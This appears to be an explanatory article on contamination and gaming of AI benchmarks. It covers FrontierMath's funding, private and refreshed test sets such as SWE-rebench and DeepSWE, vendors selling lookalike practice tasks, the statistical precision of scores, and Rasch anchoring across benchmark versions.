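In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that the materials would not be used for training. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI staff said the company had not trained on the problems or on data inspired by them, and had not used them to guide o3's development. There is no public evidence to the contrary.

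The second part of that denial matters more than the first. Without training on any of them, a company with 250 problems and their full solutions can describe their style to hired mathematicians and order thousands more, or score every experimental model on them and keep the training recipe that does best. Competitors without the problems can do neither as precisely. An agreement that covers only the original materials would permit both.

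For the 50-problem hold-out, OpenAI was to receive the questions but not the solutions. This is a real improvement on the original arrangement because it lets Epoch AI test models on problems whose solutions no developer has been given. However, OpenAI can still learn the exact topics and format from the questions. The hold-out is also small. If a model solves about half the problems, the difference between its scores on 250 problems and on 50 has a standard error of nearly eight points, so an unfair advantage of ten points could easily go unnoticed. An advantage from training on similar problems would raise both scores, so comparing them would not reveal it.

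Epoch AI was not necessarily wrong to take the money, since difficult problems are expensive and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay for hundreds of them. But when a benchmark tests its funder's own models, the publisher should at least name the funder next to the scores and describe what the funder has seen.

### Secret questions, published design

Truong and colleagues describe this conflict in general terms. A company may, like Mercor, run a benchmark while selling services to AI developers, and if the benchmark is private, outsiders can't check whether it favours the company's customers. They discuss SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by Scale AI, the data company whose contractors reportedly worked on xAI's leaderboard project. Scale AI publishes the broad categories SEAL covers but keeps the datasets and scoring thresholds secret.

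One proposal is to keep a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private but publish its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its publisher protects the current questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

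Studies like those would be useful for AI benchmarks. Few evaluators publish evidence that models with higher scores on their private test also do better on work designed by someone else. Such evidence would help a buyer more than seeing the test questions would, and it would also show when targeted training had weakened the connection.

Detailed specifications help outsiders judge whether a test is fair, but developers can also use them to decide what lookalike data to order. The SAT's live questions are secret, yet a large preparation industry works largely from its published specifications and practice tests. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation has published the goals and the scoring formula but left many of the private games' mechanics out of the public set. This protects the test better, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the private games measure what the foundation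 says they do.

Truong and colleagues also draw on an economic model that offers a compromise, in which an employer tells workers that it will use one of two sets of performance weights, but not which one. Under some conditions, cautious workers then spread their effort across all the measures. An evaluator could similarly publish ten skills that a private test may cover but keep their weights secret. A developer could still buy lookalike data for all ten, but that would cost more and come closer to improving its AI model in general. The evaluator would have to reveal the weights afterwards so that readers could interpret the scores, and would need different weights for the next round.

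## Replacing the test with new tasks

Even a private test becomes less secret each time someone runs it, so some evaluators keep replacing the items. For new items, they collect work created after a model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), pay experts to write tasks, or have a program fill in templates.

| Source of new items | What stops leakage | What a developer can still prepare for |
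|---|---|---|
| Work dated after the training cutoff | The item didn't exist when the developer collected its data | Older work from the same source, in the same format |
| Tasks newly written by experts | Nobody had published a solution before the release | More tasks that similar experts write to the same description |
| Templates that a program fills in | Each version has its own numbers, and usually its own answer | All versions of a template at once |

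The difference between leakage and preparation is clearest with templates. A program that rewrites the baker problem with 2 to 20 trays, 5 to 24 rolls per tray, and any number of rolls sold that leaves at least one unsold can produce 60,230 different problems, if at least one roll is always sold. Remembering the answer "25" is then almost useless. But the solution is always to multiply and then subtract, so a developer who trains a model on ten thousand of these problems has in effect prepared it for the other fifty thousand.

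Apple researchers built GSM-Symbolic in 2024 by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates that generate new versions. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that the models relied partly on the familiar wording and numbers. A model trained on questions from these templates probably wouldn't show this drop.

### How SWE-rebench dates its tasks

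The best-known drop in scores at a cutoff comes from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. When it launched in 2024, a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones. But comparing scores by date only helps while new problems are added. According to systems-analysis.ru (2026), the latest public release as of July 2026 ended with problems from April 2025. A developer building a model in 2026 could have trained on all 1,055 problems in that release.

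LiveBench covers six areas, including mathematics and language. The UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* describes replacing all the questions every six months and withholding the newest ones from publication.

SWE-rebench, run by a research team at the cloud company Nebius, has published more regular updates in 2026. Its process has five steps:

1. Collect recent GitHub issues and the pull requests that resolved them, as SWE-bench does.
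2. Filter them for quality, difficulty and tests that run reliably.
3. Package each task with the software it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine.
4. Give every model the same simple harness and prompts, and five attempts at each task.
5. Mark a result in red if any of its tasks are older than the model's release.

The last step is cautious, because a model's training data usually ends some time before its release. It also leaves the newest models with the fewest clean tasks. GPT-5.4's version name includes the date 5 March 2026, so under this rule its score on February's tasks counts as possibly contaminated.

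Another weakness of a dated task is that its solution is already online by the time of the test. SWE-rebench (2026) therefore turned off web search for two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no option to turn it off, so the team checked by hand that it hadn't relied on outside searches.

The SWE-rebench team released 48 tasks for January 2026 and 57 for February. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that in May the team moved to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. By late June the full collection had 860 tasks, according to Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026).

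These batches can't easily reveal a drop at a model's cutoff, because scores vary so much from one batch to the next. The January figures below come from AI-Radar and SWE-rebench, and the February figures from SWE-rebench:

| Model | January tasks | February tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
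| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

Between the two batches, the team removed the limit of 80 steps per attempt and took a worked demonstration out of the prompt. For some tasks, it also began telling models the names of functions that the tests call. The gains could come from these changes, from easier tasks or from both. A contamination effect of five points would be hard to detect among score changes this large.

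### How Datacurve built DeepSWE

When experts write tasks from scratch, the solutions aren't already public. DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released on 26 May 2026, has 113 such tasks set in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. The answers to SWE-bench Verified reached training data through crawlers that collected open-source projects' code. Datacurve doesn't submit its solutions to the projects, so a crawler that collects the projects' code won't pick them up.

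In *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) says the company chose active projects with more than 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Many of the task writers maintain those projects or are core contributors to them. One task, quoted in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to extend a small programming language so that users can select every second or third element of a list. The prompts are about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, but the reference solutions are about five times as long, at 668 lines on average.

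People also wrote the graders by hand to check what the finished program does rather than how the model built it. For example, if a task asks for a function that can run both immediate and delayed operations, the grader runs one of each and checks that the function waits for the delayed one to finish. The model can give its internal functions any name, whereas in SWE-bench Verified a correct solution could fail because the tests expected a name the model couldn't guess.

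Within days of the release, Kim ran each reference solution through its task's grader (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). All 113 failed at first because of a fault in Kim's set-up. After Kim fixed it, four still failed, and they failed again when run one at a time. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the surrounding software. If all four tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 96.5%. This limit would have mattered little in the early results, when GPT-5.5 led with 70%, but it would affect comparisons between models that score close to it.

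Kim also searched the project's code and discussions for one task's solution and found no trace of it. That supports Datacurve's claim of originality, but for only one of the 113 tasks. Datacurve's evidence that its graders are accurate is also limited, because its audit measured how often they disagreed with an AI judge, which can also be wrong.

The tasks are also fairly narrow. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too little bug-finding and restructuring of existing code, both of which take up much of a programmer's time. *RealSWE* (2026) found that only 19 of the 113 tasks had descriptions detailed enough to rearrange into different kinds of user request, and all 19 were requests for new features. DeepSWE's prompts are short by design, so the lack of detail isn't a defect in itself. But the narrow range of tasks makes the benchmark easy to describe to a supplier as short requests for substantial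 new features in popular projects, with tests of the program's behaviour.

Datacurve is itself such a supplier. AI Engineer's *Datacurve* lists RL environments, ready-made datasets and worked demonstrations among the products the company sells to AI developers. Datacurve recruits programmers through a platform that pays bounties for completed challenges, and Maginative's *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry* reports more than 14,000 contributors. Shi presents DeepSWE as part of the company's effort to show that its training data improves models. Datacurve therefore has the same conflict of interest as Mercor, although there is no public evidence that it has sold practice tasks modelled on DeepSWE.

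DeepSWE's protection against leakage also began to weaken on the day of its release, because Datacurve published the tasks with their graders and reference solutions. A model whose training ended in April 2026 can't have learned from them, but one trained that autumn could have. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of expert-written coding tasks, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Its makers compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to find near copies. These precautions should delay leakage, though a developer can still study the 24 public tasks and commission similar ones.

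### Ordering practice for the recipe

Each of these benchmarks takes its tasks from particular sources and has a set format, difficulty and grading method. Developers who buy practice data order tasks that match these features, so the data remains just as useful when new tasks of the same kind replace the old ones.

Toloka's catalogue *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game* offers 1,500 private command-line tasks, described as "Terminal-Bench 4.0 compliant", for both training and evaluation. The tasks keep the grader separate from the model's workspace. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a buyer could get more than 20 practice tasks for every test task. Surge AI also sells command-line tasks with hidden verifiers. Neither company's catalogue names its buyers.

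An order like this takes little time compared with the interval between refreshes. Toloka promises samples within 24 hours and says it can start production to a customer's specification within 48 hours. Finishing takes longer, but 200 engineers each writing one task a week would produce a thousand tasks in five weeks. A developer could then have several more weeks for training before LiveBench's next six-monthly replacement. About eight months passed between Terminal-Bench 2.0, in November 2025, and the new task set of version 3.0, according to Snorkel AI, a data company.

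Even if the test's tasks were replaced every month, a developer wouldn't need to order new training data each time. Practice on Python bug reports bought in January helps about as much with December's bug reports as with February's. The time it takes to commission new data matters only when the test's tasks start being made in a different way.

In Surge AI's coding experiment, the Kimi model gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 10.7 on version 3.0, whose tasks were different and much harder. This suggests that much of the benefit of practice can carry over to new tasks, but testing on new tasks alone can't separate general improvement from practice for the format.

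### Fresh items or precise scores

Evaluators who replace items often can usually afford only a few at a time, which makes each score less certain. For a model that solves a share p of n items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, 100 new items give a standard error of 5 points, and it takes 400 to halve that to 2.5.

Comparisons between models can be somewhat more precise, because two models that attempt the same items tend to fail on many of the same ones. Only the items that one model solves and the other doesn't affect the lead. Suppose two nearly equal models differ on one item in five:

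| Number of items | Example | Standard error of one score at 50% | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | 6.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | – | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 110 | SWE-rebench, March to May 2026 | 4.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 400 | – | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 860 | SWE-rebench's collection by June 2026 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

A lead usually needs to be about twice its standard error before readers can trust it, which means about 12 points in SWE-rebench's February batch. The top 21 entries in that batch were within eight points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

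SWE-rebench lists much smaller errors, such as ±0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but these measure how much the score varies between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Opus solved 34 of the 57 tasks on all five attempts and 17 on none, so its total barely changed from one attempt to the next. On a different set of 57 tasks, chance could easily move its score by six points.

Such a ranking can be unstable. In January, Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points. SWE-rebench called this a substantial advantage, but it amounts to about three tasks out of 48. In February, K2.5 led by 1.1 points, although the changes in method may have helped it.

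Under the assumptions in the table, an evaluator would need about 320 items to confirm a five-point lead. Collecting them at 50 a month would take more than six months, and the oldest could by then be in a new model's training data. Experts could write all 320 at once, but each refresh would cost $64,000 to $640,000 at the market prices reported earlier. This is a good reason to collect dated items automatically, even though their quality is harder to control.

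### Linking one version to the next

When every item changes, a lower score may mean a weaker model or a harder test. To help tell which, designers of exams for people repeat some old items, called anchors, in each new version. If a model does as well as before on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new items are probably harder.

A common way to do the calculation is the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty z. The probability of a correct answer is

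P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of solving the task is 50%. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fits a version of this statistical model to 36,289 results from 68 model entries on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The fit places the models and tasks on a single scale. An evaluator could extend that scale to new tasks by repeating some of the old ones.

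Suppose all the items in an old version have difficulty 0. Model A answers 73% of the anchors correctly, which corresponds to an ability of 1. It answers 50% of the new items correctly, so their difficulty is also 1. Model B takes only the new items and scores 60%, which gives it an ability of about 1.4. On the old version, B would have scored about 80%.

Now suppose that A has trained on the anchors and gets 85% of them right. Its estimated ability is then about 1.7, and because it still scores 50% on the new items, their estimated difficulty is also about 1.7. B's 60% on the new items now converts to 89% on the old version instead of 80%. B gains nine points without having seen any anchors, because A's training on them made the new items look harder than they are.

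Anchors are especially exposed to this because they stay in use longest. Evaluators can keep them private, retire each one after two versions, and drop any that suddenly become easier than the other anchors. They can also use many models to set the scale, so that one contaminated model has less influence. These measures don't help much if most developers have bought similar practice data, because their models would improve on the anchors and the new items together, and the linked scores would show the improvement as higher ability.

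A new version of a benchmark may contain no new tasks. Terminal-Bench's August 2026 update, version 4.0, kept 66 of version 3.0's 74 tasks, revised about 20 of them and added none. According to Terminal-Bench, the makers dropped two tasks because solutions had become public and two because all the latest models they considered solved them every time. They dropped the other four because of model refusals and quality or compatibility problems. The more than 40 unchanged tasks make it easy to link scores across the two versions, but a developer who had prepared for 3.0 was already prepared for 4.0.

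### Changing the kind of task

Evaluators can make training on old tasks less valuable by changing the kind of task they set. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced three Challenges, in each of which a model must complete one large project on its own. Training on thousands of short command-line tasks gives a model less direct practice for these projects, although habits such as checking its work may still help. The makers kept the older format alongside the Challenges because it gives quick results on a wider range of skills.

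The ARC Prize Foundation made a bigger change when it replaced grid puzzles with games. Inkling 2 Small, which did well on the puzzles, scored close to zero on the games. But a new format may not protect a test for long, because sellers can copy it once examples are public. The best models had nearly perfect scores on the games within about six months, whether or not their developers had prepared for them.

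Changing the task also makes it hard to compare scores over time. The Kimi model that Surge AI trained scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.1% on version 3.0, so a graph joining the two scores would show a steep drop even though only the test had changed. Anchors can't fully solve this problem, because the Rasch model assumes that both versions measure the same ability. If a model can be excellent at puzzles but very poor at games, a single number can't describe its ability at both.

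Running the same models on the old and new tests for a while would at least show whether their ranking changes. But evaluators have to pay for the extra runs, and often stop testing older models instead. On SWE-rebench's leaderboard, 63 of the 97 rows had no score for February 2026.

A benchmark could keep a familiar part, with private anchor items to track scores over time, and add a part whose format the evaluator doesn't reveal before the test. If one model did much worse than its rivals only on the unfamiliar part, its developer might have prepared it for the familiar one, or it might lack a skill that the new tasks require. The evaluator would also need more items, because splitting a 100-item test into two equal parts would raise the standard error of each part's score from 5 points to about 7.
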